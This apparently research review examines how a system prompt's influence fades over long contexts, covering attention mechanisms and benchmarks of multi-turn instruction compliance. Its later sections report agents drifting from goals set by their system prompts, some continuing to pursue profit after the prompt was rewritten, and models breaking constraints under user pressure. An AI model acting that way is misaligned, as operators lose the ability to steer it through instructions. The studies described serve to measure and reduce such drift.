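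Nakanishi arrived at the logarithm through an experiment in which a model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for every context size up to 1,024 tokens. The learned multipliers followed a logarithmic curve. Models trained with the new function from the start gave relevant tokens much more attention and could find a planted fact reasonably well in contexts about ten times longer than those in training. A model converted only after training did worse on short contexts.

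Theorists disagree about how fast the multiplier should grow. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified model in which the critical rate is ln n. Much slower growth makes all tokens collapse towards one direction, and much faster growth stops them exchanging information. The paper presents this result as a justification for the scaling already used in Qwen models. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right rate depends on how many competitors have logits close to the maximum, which explains why earlier proposals ranged from √(ln n) to (ln n)². *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that heads have different needs, so a single rate for all of them is inadequate.

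*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies dilution as the reason models fail to find the right document among a million tokens, and tests length-dependent scaling as one remedy. But a search question usually shares words or meaning with the document it needs, which gives that document a high logit. The instruction "Always reply in French" has no such link to a question about trains, so scaling may help a system prompt less than the retrieval results suggest.

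### Windowed layers

All of this assumes that every token can attend to every earlier one. To save memory and computation, many recent models include layers where this is not true. Of the 101 models in LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 27 combine local layers with global ones, 15 use linear attention in some layers, 7 use other recurrent layers, and 10 use learned sparse attention to select tokens. A few models appear in more than one group.

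In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to the most recent w tokens. With a window of 4,096 tokens and a 500-token prompt that has no logit advantage, the prompt's share follows the dilution formula down to 12%, when the window is full. Over the next 500 tokens, the prompt leaves the window and its share drops to exactly zero. Neither a logit advantage nor length-dependent scaling can prevent this, because the softmax no longer includes the prompt's tokens.

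Once the prompt is outside the window, a model whose layers are all windowed can use it only indirectly, through later tokens that have absorbed its content. A model that also has global layers can still attend to the prompt directly, but only in those layers. The prompt's share of attention is then zero in the windowed layers and diluted as usual in the global ones. Its average over all layers would therefore fall sharply when the context outgrows the window, which a researcher could mistake for a change in the model's behaviour.

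### Sparse and compressed attention

Sparse attention can let a model attend to the system prompt at any distance, but only if the prompt is selected. In *DeepSeek-V4*, one type of layer first merges each short run of tokens into a single entry. A small scoring module called an indexer then ranks all the entries for the current token, and the attention heads use only the highest-ranked ones, plus a window of recent tokens. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers in the smaller V4-Flash work this way and select 512 entries each.

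Selection stops dilution inside the softmax because the number of competing entries no longer grows. A selected prompt entry competes with 511 other selected entries and a recent window of fixed size, whether the context holds 20,000 tokens or a million. But entries must first compete for selection by the indexer, and that competition still grows with the context. If each entry covered four tokens, a million-token context would have 250,000 entries, and only about 0.2% of them would be selected. An instruction that ranks 513th gets a weight of zero. In these layers, the prompt's share could stay high for a long time and then drop to zero from one token to the next, or disappear and return as the subject changes.

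V4-Flash has another 20 layers that merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries. Dilution continues there much as before, because merging shrinks the prompt and the context by the same factor. A 500-token prompt becomes about four entries, and a million-token context becomes about 7,800. Recent text has an advantage in these layers, because each token in the recent window keeps its own entry while 128 older tokens share one.

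Merging also makes the prompt share harder to define. An entry may cover the last words of the system prompt and the first words of the user's message, with a single weight for both. A 20-word safety rule shares an entry with a hundred or so other tokens, so its own share cannot be measured. The design is still changing. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the first two layers use only a sliding window, and the other 38 use a revised form of compressed sparse attention.

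These models train with the restrictions in place, as *LeanSparse* (2026) notes of V4-Flash, so they can adapt to them. An indexer might learn to select system instructions reliably, or it might equally learn to favour whatever helps predict the next token, which in a long coding session is usually recent code.

### Linear attention and state-space layers

Linear attention and the related state-space layers store the text in a fixed-size running state instead of a list of past tokens. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give the formula for Mamba-2, a widely used state-space design. The contribution of an early token i to the output at token t is

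match(t, i) × a(i+1) × a(i+2) × … × a(t) × content(i)

The match measures how well what the layer reads now fits what it wrote at token i. Each a is a retention factor that the layer computes from the token at that position. If every factor is 0.999, a prompt keeps 37% of its strength after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.005% after 10,000. This decline is exponential and, over long distances, far steeper than dilution, which would reduce the prompt's share by roughly nine tenths over the same stretch.

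The factors can be higher than 0.999, though. At 0.9999, the prompt still has 37% of its strength after 10,000 tokens. Because the factors depend on the input, a layer can learn to keep what it has stored while processing irrelevant text. In Mamba-2, each head applies a single factor per token to its whole state, so a head that clears out old web pages also weakens the system prompt stored with them. Since the state has a fixed size, later text can interfere with the prompt even if nothing decays.

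These contributions can be negative and need not sum to 1, so such layers have no prompt share. Most models that use them, including the recent Qwen models, also keep some softmax layers, where the prompt's tokens remain individually available. Tan and colleagues note that the developer MiniMax moved from a linear hybrid back to full attention.

In a hybrid, the few softmax layers have to do most of the exact recall, and dilution still applies to them. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) tested small hybrids on finding planted facts in texts longer than those they had trained on. The best combination restricted the linear layers to a window of recent text and multiplied the softmax layers' logits by a logarithm of the text's length.

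## How the prompt's influence survives or fades inside the model

Dilution, windowed layers and sparse selection all lower the attention weight that a late token gives to the system prompt, but the prompt's effect does not necessarily fall by the same amount. If a head gives the prompt 1% of its attention, the other 99% goes to later tokens, whose hidden states may already contain information from the prompt.

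### The direct path and the relay

The direct path carries information from a prompt token to the current token in one step, while the relay carries it through tokens in between. Three tokens and two layers are enough to show both. Suppose the system prompt is the word "French" and the user's message is "Hello there". Each layer has one attention head, and each token has a number for how much of the prompt's information its hidden state holds. That number is 1 for "French" throughout and starts at 0 for the other two tokens. The attention weights below are invented and are the same in both layers.

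| Current token | Weight on "French" | Weight on "Hello" | Weight on "there" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | 0.4 | 0.6 | none |
| there | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In the first layer, "Hello" picks up 0.4 and "there" 0.1, all from "French". In the second layer, "there" picks up another 0.1 from "French", 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from "Hello", and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 from its own earlier state. Together with the 0.1 from the first layer, that makes 0.44, even though the prompt share for "there" was only 0.1 in each layer. Of this total, 0.20 came by the direct path and 0.24 by relay, counting what a token picks up from itself as relay, as Xiang does.

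If "there" could not attend to "French", its other two weights would scale up to 0.56 and 0.44. It would still end with 0.56 × 0.4, or about 0.22, so half the effect would remain with a prompt share of zero.

Blocking experiments on trained models find the same thing. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, and stops the last token before the answer from attending to the question. The model still answers, though sometimes differently, because the punctuation and other tokens after the question already carry its content. A model can also depend on such a relay to reach its answer. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a model works out which item comes next at one token and uses the result at a later token. Blocking the 16 heads that carry the result left the answer unchanged in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% for 16 random heads from the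 same layers.

Attending to the instruction directly is more selective than receiving it through a later token. An attention head can raise or lower its weight on "French", but when it attends to "Hello" it gets the greeting and the instruction mixed together. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) argues that this is true of relays in general, because a later token cannot separate out what any one early token contributed.

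Researchers can estimate both paths by multiplying attention weights through the layers, as in the example, and allowing for the part of each hidden state that passes through a layer unchanged. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) compares such estimates with the measured influence of each input token in 30 combinations of model and dataset. Estimating that unchanged part separately for each layer cut the average error by about 85%, compared with ignoring it or assuming a fixed value.

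### The prompt offset over distance

Xiang's experiment tracks the prompt offset, introduced earlier as the difference between the hidden states of two runs with different prompts and the same later text:

Δ(t) = h_B(t) − h_A(t)

Here h_A(t) and h_B(t) are the hidden states at a given layer, t tokens after prompts A and B.

The main test used 400 pairs of prompts, 100 of each of four kinds: a sentence and the same sentence with one word swapped, a sentence and its paraphrase, an English sentence and its French translation, and two unrelated sentences. After each pair came eight Wikipedia passages, all by human writers. Xiang averaged the offset over the eight passages, which keeps the part that does not depend on the later text, and scaled each entry of the vector by how much it normally varies between passages. The size of the result fell roughly as a power of the distance:

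size of offset ∝ t^(−α)

The offset would not fade if α were 0, and would fade as fast as the prompt's share does under pure dilution if α were 1. With an exponent of 0.6, making the context ten times longer leaves 10^(−0.6), or about a quarter, of the offset.

| Model | State | α in layer 1 | α in layer 3 | α in last layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | untrained | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
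| Pythia-160m | trained | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | untrained | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1b | trained | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | untrained | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | trained | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | trained | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Beyond the first layers, the exponent is about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. When the context grows tenfold, a trained model keeps 20% to 28% of the offset, and an untrained one keeps 32% to 63%. Pure dilution would leave 10%, so the prompt's effect fades more slowly in these layers than dilution alone would predict.

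Training speeds up the fading, which is odd because a trained model has learned to use its context, while an untrained one has random weights. The split between the two paths, described below, partly explains this.

How the prompts differed had little effect on the decay rate. In the last layer measured in trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a single swapped word. The offset between paraphrases shrank somewhat more slowly, with an exponent of 0.59. A bigger difference between prompts makes the offset larger at every distance without changing how fast it shrinks. At an exponent of 0.6, an offset that starts twice as large takes about three times as many tokens to shrink to any given size, so the influence of a more distinctive system prompt might last longer.

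In trained models, the later text affects how fast the prompt's influence fades. When Xiang put the Wikipedia sentences in random order, the last-layer exponent in Pythia-1b dropped from 0.60 to 0.48 for swapped words and from 0.62 to 0.53 for unrelated sentences. Shuffling changed almost nothing in untrained models. Xiang suggests that coherent text displaces the prompt by giving the deep layers relevant recent material to attend to, but has not tested this. If so, a long, coherent task would weaken a system prompt more than the same amount of disconnected chat.

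In the deep layers of trained models, the direction of the offset depends partly on the later text, so averaging over passages cancels some of it. Without that cancellation, the exponents in layers 6 to 11 of Pythia-160m are 0.52 to 0.57 instead of 0.58 to 0.67. Some of the apparent fading is therefore a change in the direction of the prompt's effect rather than a loss of it.

### How training changes the two paths

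An attention head's output is a weighted sum of values, so it is easy to split into the direct path (terms from prompt tokens) and the relay (terms from later tokens). Xiang computed both sums in each run of Pythia-160m and subtracted one run's sums from the other's. The split omits the small networks that follow attention, but the two parts together reproduced the measured exponents to within 0.06.

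The table shows layer 11 at three points in training. The relay's portion is the share of the squared offset that comes from the relay at the longest distances, around 1,000 tokens.

| Training step | α, direct path | α, relay | Relay's portion | α, whole offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 97% | 0.35 |
| 512 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 88% | 0.67 |
| 143,000 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 53% | 0.65 |

Before training, attention is spread almost evenly across tokens. The direct path from the prompt fades by dilution as tokens are added, but the relay hardly fades, because every new token picks up a little of the prompt's influence and passes it on. After 1,000 tokens, nearly all of the remaining offset comes through the relay. Layer 1 has no relay, so its offset fades by dilution alone.

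By step 512, roughly a billion tokens into training, the relay had started to fade too, and attention was spread much less evenly across tokens. The relay may plausibly have faded because heads that focus on a few useful tokens no longer collect the traces of the prompt scattered across all the others, though the experiment does not isolate this cause.

At the end of training, the whole offset fades with an exponent of 0.65, faster than either of its parts. This can happen because the parts are vectors that point partly in opposite directions at long distances. For example, along one dimension the direct path might contribute 10 and the relay −5, and in a context ten times as long they might contribute 4 and −3. The direct path keeps 40% of its contribution and the relay 60%, but their sum drops from 5 to 1, which is 20% of its original value.

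Some of this cancellation is an artifact of attention weights adding up to 1. Any weight that one prompt loses relative to the other goes to the later tokens and appears in the relay with the opposite sign. Xiang regards only the sum as reliable at this stage. The 53% figure is therefore poor evidence that the relay provides half of the prompt's influence in a trained model.

### The conditional no-hair theorem

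Xiang also proves an upper limit on the offset. For a model with L layers and prompts of at most P tokens,

δ(t) ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

Here δ(t) is the length of the offset vector after the last layer, and C is a constant that depends on the model's weights but not on t or P. When the text is long enough, the offset must shrink almost in proportion to 1/t, slowed only by powers of log t.

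The name comes from physics, where a "no-hair" theorem holds that a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it, such as its mass. The theorem about transformers applies only when both runs have the same later text. The next-token probabilities then also become the same, whichever prompt each run started with.

In the proof, the prompt's influence after the first layer comes only through the direct path, and dilution limits it to a multiple of P/t. A head in the second layer also averages over the offsets of all the later tokens. The average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/t is about (ln t)/t, so the relay contributes one factor of ln t. Each further layer averages again and can add another such factor.

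Xiang exactly solves a simplified model in which attention is spread evenly over the tokens, the prompt has 30 tokens, and each layer passes on what it collects at full strength. After one layer, the offset is 9% of its value at the prompt when 300 tokens have followed, and 1% when 3,000 have. After two layers, it is 40% at 300 tokens and 7% at 3,000. The relay makes the offset much larger and slows its decline, but doesn't stop it.

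Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, arrives at the same powers of the logarithm by another route. In an untrained network of H layers, with attention only, the influence of a token that sits a fraction x of the way through the text is proportional to

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

For a system prompt, x shrinks towards zero as the text grows, which produces the logarithms. A fuller version of the formula ranked the positions in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. It also implies that the opening tokens influence the end of the text more than middle tokens do, because more relay routes start from them. Chowdhury finds that this pattern survives training. A system prompt's influence may therefore fade but remain stronger than that of an instruction the user gave halfway through.

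*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) contains a theorem that, as a network gets deeper, the information in its later tokens converges on the tokens of a fixed prefix. The theorem concerns adding layers while the text stays fixed. The earlier result, which it seems to contradict, concerns adding text while the number of layers stays fixed, as happens in a conversation.

The theorem is of little use for predicting what happens in real conversations. As with the dilution bound, the constant C is enormous in trained networks. The logarithms also make the limit fall more slowly than "almost 1/t" suggests. Even ignoring C, the limit at 10,000 tokens is still 35% of its value at 1,000 tokens for a 12-layer model, and 79% for an 80-layer model. The measured exponents of around 0.6 neither confirm the theorem nor conflict with it.

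The proof's assumptions also exclude many recent models. It covers softmax attention over the whole context with logits that stay within fixed limits, so it does not apply to sliding windows, linear attention or logits that grow with the length of the text. It also requires that hidden states never come too close to zero before the model rescales them, because rescaling would then magnify small differences. Xiang checked this requirement only on sample sequences of about 1,000 tokens.

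The theorem limits the prompt's effect only on each next token separately, and the sum of these limits grows without bound as the reply gets longer. If the prompt changes the model's choice at only one token in a thousand late in a conversation, a 1,000-token reply still has about a 63% chance of containing at least one changed choice, and everything after that choice may differ.

### Evidence from larger models

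The exponents come from one author's experiments on models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, over distances of at most 2,048 tokens. The trained models in the offset experiment had only been pretrained to predict general text, so nothing had taught them to treat an opening passage as an instruction. A model trained on dialogue may well lose its system prompt at a different rate, as Xiang acknowledges. Extrapolating to longer distances is also risky, because the fading in trained Qwen2.5-0.5B slowed in every layer over the last doubling of distance, to exponents between 0.23 and 0.57. An exponent of 0.6 might be far off at 100,000 tokens.

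Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, used a similar design on five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, three of them instruction-tuned. They had a model write poems about animals, then gave it the same poems after a prompt that asked for a rating. They compared each token's probability under the two prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities differed by 0.034 on average, compared with 0.010 when the second prompt only reworded the request for a poem. The larger gap shrank as the poem went on, halving about every 84 tokens according to the fitted curve.

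In gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, the gap levelled off and stayed above the gap for reworded prompts. Both models are instruction-tuned, which might teach a model to keep using its instructions, but Mistral-7B-Instruct behaved like the untuned models. Also, 100 tokens of poetry is too little to show that the effect is permanent.

Averages can also hide large effects at a few tokens. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which write longer solutions when their reasoning starts with "Okay" than when it starts with "First". They swapped only that first word in an existing solution and kept the next 199 tokens. On school maths problems, the smallest model's remaining reasoning shrank from about 1,460 tokens to 525, and the model still got nearly as many answers right.

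The changed word had hardly any effect on most of the later predictions. The most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. When the researchers blocked attention to the first word at only those positions, the difference in length between the two openings shrank by 51% to 96%. Much of the length difference evidently came from direct attention to the first word, even hundreds of tokens later. If a few tokens decide whether a reply follows a rule, compliance could depend on the system prompt in the same way. An offset averaged over windows of 16 tokens would largely obscure this dependence.

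Deleting the prompt's stored keys and values is a cruder test of the direct path. Models keep these vectors in a cache, and some systems drop part of it to save memory. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) applies one such method to prompts with several checkable instructions. With the cache nearly intact, the model almost always followed instructions about which language to use. Compliance fell quickly as the method removed more, so what the remaining tokens had absorbed was not enough to maintain it. However, the test used single replies, so few later tokens had had a chance to absorb anything.

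*Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) provides evidence that an offset in the hidden state can change what a model writes. Xu and Sheng averaged the difference between hidden states with and without a style prompt over 10,000 requests, then altered the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to strengthen that direction. Across eight styles, including French, the altered model kept to the style in 95% of replies without any system prompt. The figure was 99% with an ordinary system prompt. They measured the difference right after a short request, when it is presumably near its largest, so the result does not show how small an offset can get before the model loses the style.

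### The generated text as a third route

In all the shared-text experiments, the same text followed both prompts. In a real conversation, the system prompt also shapes the model's replies, which stay in the context and affect later replies. The prompt influences later replies in this way even if its offset has faded to nothing.

Xiang tested whether a prompt's influence lasts by letting two small models write freely, producing 32 texts for each prompt. A simple classifier then used the word counts from a short stretch of each text (32 tokens for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 8 for Pythia-160m) to decide which of two prompts the text had followed. Random guessing would be right half the time.

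After 512 tokens, the classifier could still identify the language of the prompt, with an accuracy of 0.81 for Qwen and 0.84 for Pythia. It could no longer detect a changed word, a paraphrase or a switch to the style of a news report. The test used only three scenes, and random splits of the texts from a single prompt sometimes gave accuracies of about 0.6, well below the results for language.

The hidden state did not preserve language much better than a changed word. With shared text, the exponent in layers 3 to 11 of Pythia-160m was 0.54 to 0.65 for language and 0.61 to 0.69 for one changed word. Language lasted because each French sentence makes the next one more likely to be French, but this loop can break by chance. In Qwen, between 4 and 11 of the 32 texts per scene changed language partway through, mostly to Chinese.

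The opening of a reply seems especially important. In *When to Evict, Not What to Keep*, Kang and Yoo (2026) cut the cache of Llama-3.1-8B to 128 tokens per head while it worked on long documents. When they made the cut before the model had processed any of its own answer, it scored 42.2 on a set of 16 tasks. Waiting for one more token raised the score to 46.3, as good as with the full cache. They hypothesize that the first words determine the course of the answer. In another test, they restored 36% of the lost attention weight by merging the deleted entries into new ones, but without the original content, the score did not improve.

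Instructions that visibly affect every reply can therefore reinforce themselves. Each time the model follows an instruction about language, tone or layout, its reply adds another example to the context. These examples grow more influential as the conversation goes on, according to Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*. They averaged the attention weights in the last layer during agent tasks and found that as the context gets longer, attention to the model's own earlier replies rises and attention to the system prompt falls. The tenth token of a new reply, for example, attends strongly to tokens around the tenth position of earlier replies, which suggests copying.

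The same loop can preserve mistakes, and the agents in that study tended to repeat earlier actions that had not worked. Deleting most of the history at regular intervals raised Qwen3-8B's average score over eight tasks from 54 to 69, although the shorter context could have helped for other reasons too. If a chatbot told to reply in French replies once in English, that reply becomes an example that later replies may follow. If each reply had a 2% chance of switching to English and the switch were permanent, only 36% of conversations would still be in French after 50 replies. A user who writes in English adds pressure to switch, which Xiang's models did not face because they wrote on their own.

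This route does little to reinforce prohibitions, since obeying them usually leaves no example to copy. A rule for a rare event, such as asking for an order number before any refund, also leaves no example until the event occurs, perhaps 200 messages in. Such rules depend only on the direct path and the relay. So if a chatbot told to reply in French still does so after 100 replies, that is weak evidence that it would still apply the refund rule from the same system prompt.

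## How compliance changes as conversations and agent runs grow

Attention weights and hidden states matter to a developer only if the chatbot eventually stops following its system prompt. Most tests of instruction following check one answer to one question, so they cannot detect this. Li and colleagues built a benchmark for whole conversations and used it to measure the drift that attention decay is supposed to explain.

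### Eight rounds of self-chat

The benchmark has 100 system prompts in five categories: the language of the replies, their format, multiple-choice answers, the chatbot's character, and facts to remember. Each prompt has a probe question and a short program that scores the answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the probe is the question about London, and the score is a language detector's confidence that the answer is in French. Some probes invite a reply that breaks the instruction. For example, a chatbot told to respond joyfully has to describe its most disappointing experience, and a sentiment analyser scores the answer.

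The test has four steps:

1. Give two copies of a model different system prompts. One copy plays the user and the other is under test.
2. Let them talk for eight rounds.
3. Go back to each round, replace the user's message with the probe question, and have the tested copy answer it.
4. Score the answers with the program.

Each prompt has the same probe in every round, so harder questions cannot explain a falling score. The answers to the probes are kept out of the conversation, so they cannot affect later rounds.

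In 200 conversations between chatbots with randomly paired system prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, although it had seen only the partner's messages. If its own prompt had merely lost influence, the model should have returned to its default behavior, so some of the change is probably imitation. Li and colleagues also tested a partner with no system prompt and concluded that the partner's instruction did not cause the drift.

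OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k kept to its prompt better, but its score still dropped by about 10%. Both models date from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to how a chatbot released in 2026 behaves over eight rounds.

### The example set by earlier replies

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, extended the test to 50 rounds. Their benchmark, VerIFY, has 28 instructions with a clear pass or fail, such as "Respond using bullet points" or "Never use the letter 'q' in a response". They put every instruction in the first user message, although they present the benchmark as a test of system instructions, so the results apply to system prompts only by analogy. The four models they tested, from the Gemma and Llama 3 families, are also old.

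The tested model writes only the last reply. The researchers assemble the rest of the conversation from existing questions and answers, so they can decide whether the earlier replies obey the instruction. They edited every earlier reply to follow the instruction in one version and to break it in another. In a third, they left the replies as they were, written by people who had never seen the instruction. The table shows how often Llama 3 70B then complied.

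| Earlier replies | 10 rounds | 25 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the instruction | 83.2% | 82.1% | 77.5% |
| Unedited | 62.5% | 52.9% | 49.3% |
| All break the instruction | 58.9% | 31.1% | 16.1% |

At 50 rounds, all three versions average between 4,600 and 4,900 tokens, with the same instruction in the same place. Distance from the instruction therefore cannot explain the 61-percentage-point gap between the top and bottom rows. Compliance fell only slightly in longer conversations when the earlier replies had followed the instruction, but it fell a great deal when they had not.

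Earlier replies that complied with the instruction raised compliance even when the researchers removed the instruction itself. With only those replies in the conversation, compliance rose from 51% at 10 rounds to 59% at 50. With neither the instruction nor those replies, it was about 35%, because many replies don't contain the letter q anyway.

The security and alignment instructions are mostly prohibitions, which a model often obeys without being told to. With unedited replies, Llama 3 70B complied with them in 78% of cases at 10 rounds, compared with 65% when it hadn't been given the instruction. At 50 rounds, the figures were 68% and 63%, so the instruction was making little difference by then.

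A single lapse can also sharply reduce compliance. In another test, the researchers inserted one violation into a conversation of obedient replies, five rounds before the end. The model then wrote the next four replies itself before the final test. At 50 rounds, Gemma 2 27B followed style instructions in only 1.5% of these cases, compared with 59% when every earlier reply had obeyed. Llama 3 70B fell only from 88% to 85%. At 10 rounds, the same lapse did not reduce Gemma 2's compliance, and it is unclear why.

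### Fifty rounds in the model's own words

A model that writes all its own replies usually obeys at first, so its early replies serve as good examples for later ones. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models this way in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 rounds each. The instructions come from real chat logs (one is "All responses must be snarky") and again appear in user messages. A simulated user then asks questions about daily life, and another model judges whether each reply complies.

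With one instruction given at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% from the first reply to the last. It fell by 38% with three instructions given together and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lost at most 12% with a single instruction, but 25% with three given together and 40% with three added one at a time.

Some of the average decline may come from truncation rather than drift. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software kept only the most recent text, which could remove the original instruction. One version of the test avoids this problem by having the user add or replace instructions every few rounds, so those in force are never more than about 15 rounds old. Accuracy still fell by 27% on average, and by 9% for Gemini. Instructions also accumulate in this version, which may account for part of the fall.

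Replacing an old instruction with a new one brought average accuracy back to its first-round level, even 40 rounds into the conversation, so a long context evidently does not stop a model from following an instruction it has just received. But accuracy then tended to drop faster than it had at the start. The replies that obeyed the old instruction were still in the context, and they may have acted as bad examples for the new one.

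### Agents that keep their goal, and agents that inherit another

An agent's system prompt often sets a goal instead of a style. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund whose system prompt told them to maximise profit. For 30 steps, the agents received messages pressing them to reduce emissions instead, including a warning about contaminated groundwater near the company's sites. No stock served both goals. The researchers measured drift by where the money was:

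drift(t) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S(t) − M(t)) / T(t)

Here S is the money in stocks that fit the system prompt's goal, M is the money in stocks that fit the opposite goal, and T is the total budget. An agent with $80 million in the right stocks and $20 million in the wrong ones scores 0.2. The score depends only on current holdings, so it can return to zero if the agent corrects its mistakes.

GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, drifted, while GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero drift for all 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations.

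The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted for 30 steps, with the system prompt unchanged. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably kept to the right goal. The content of the history evidently mattered more than its length, since Qwen3-235B had shown almost no drift over a 30-step history of its own.

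In a harder test, the agent had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to pursuing profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first 42 steps, including ten after the switch, and then a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but never sold the old holdings. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt specified that the budget included stocks already held. With a vaguer prompt, GPT-5-mini also failed to recover fully in the simpler takeover test, so some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions.

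Even rewriting the system prompt did not always help. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers edited the prompt to require lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the old instruction was no longer in the context. Their own record of pursuing profit apparently influenced them more than the new instruction did.

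Agents drifted less in a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told them to put insured patients first but they were under pressure to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models held to their goal for 45 steps, and after a takeover only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Recovery may have been easier because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. A model that moves the sickest patient up the queue may be acting on values from its training rather than losing track of the prompt.

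### Does drift level off?

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) disputes the common assumption that drift keeps growing as a conversation gets longer. In one of its two tasks, a model rewrites a passage as three formal bullet points over eight rounds, while the user pushes increasingly for anecdotes and a conversational tone. In the other, the model plays a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in τ-Bench, a customer-service simulation.

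They do not measure drift mainly by compliance. Instead, they compare the model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. The difference, D(t), is a KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. In τ-Bench it stayed within a fairly narrow band. They describe its course with a recurrence:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

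The term g is the systematic change, η is random noise within fixed limits, and δ is the effect of a reminder, if there is one. The equilibrium is the value of D at which the expected change is zero. If g is positive below that value and negative above it, the divergence keeps returning to it. To estimate the equilibrium, they fit a straight line, a + bD, to the change from one round to the next. The line crosses zero at D = −a/b. These are the results for the rewriting task without reminders:

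| Model | a | b | Equilibrium | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.7 | −0.96 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 15.5 | −1.05 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29.2 | −1.43 | 20.4 | 0.72 |

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative values of b as a restoring force that pulls the divergence back after it rises. If b is exactly −1, however, D(t) cancels out and the next value equals a plus noise, whatever the current value is. Random scatter around a constant level would give a slope of about −1 and an R² of about 0.5, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. Two of the three fits match this almost exactly, so they are consistent with a stable level but don't show that anything pulls the model back to it.

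Eight rounds also provide only seven round-to-round changes to fit. If the 26% decline in SEQUOR were spread evenly over the conversation, compliance would fall only about 4% in the first eight rounds, which would be hard to detect in such noisy data. A flat curve over eight to ten rounds therefore cannot rule out a slow decline over 50.

Using a model as the reference causes further problems. If GPT-4.1 drifts in the same direction as the tested model, the divergence between them can stay flat while both break the rules. Divergence also rises with differences in wording unrelated to the instruction. GPT-4.1's divergence from itself should be zero, but the paper gives inconsistent values of below 0.05, about 0.7 and 1.8. Stable divergence may also accompany poor compliance. In τ-Bench without reminders, another model rated how well the simulated customers kept to their profile and goal, and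 their average scores were only 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5.

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) provides more direct evidence of levelling off. Seven models each developed a research proposal over six rounds, under a brief with five to eight hard constraints. The user kept making requests such as "Make it more novel". For two of the models, Kruthof had Claude Opus 4.6 check the proposal after each of the first five rounds.

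Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stretched or broke at least one constraint in 42% of its proposals in the first round, 79% in the second and 87% in the fifth. Nearly all the decline in compliance came at the first request for changes. By the fifth round the rate had little room left to rise, but the underlying adherence score, on a scale from 0 to 4, also levelled off. GPT-5.4's rate never exceeded 21%, and its compliance didn't drop suddenly. Neither model showed a sudden drop when the user said only "Continue".

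Even so, both models could restate the constraints almost perfectly after every round. The contexts were also short, filling at most 6.3% of any of the seven models' context windows. Most of the lapses were mild, and the rates depend heavily on the judge. As the judge, Opus found lapses in 8% of GPT-5.4's final proposals and 93% of Llama 3.3 70B's. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rates ranged from 42% to 99% across the seven models.

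### Gradual, sudden or absent

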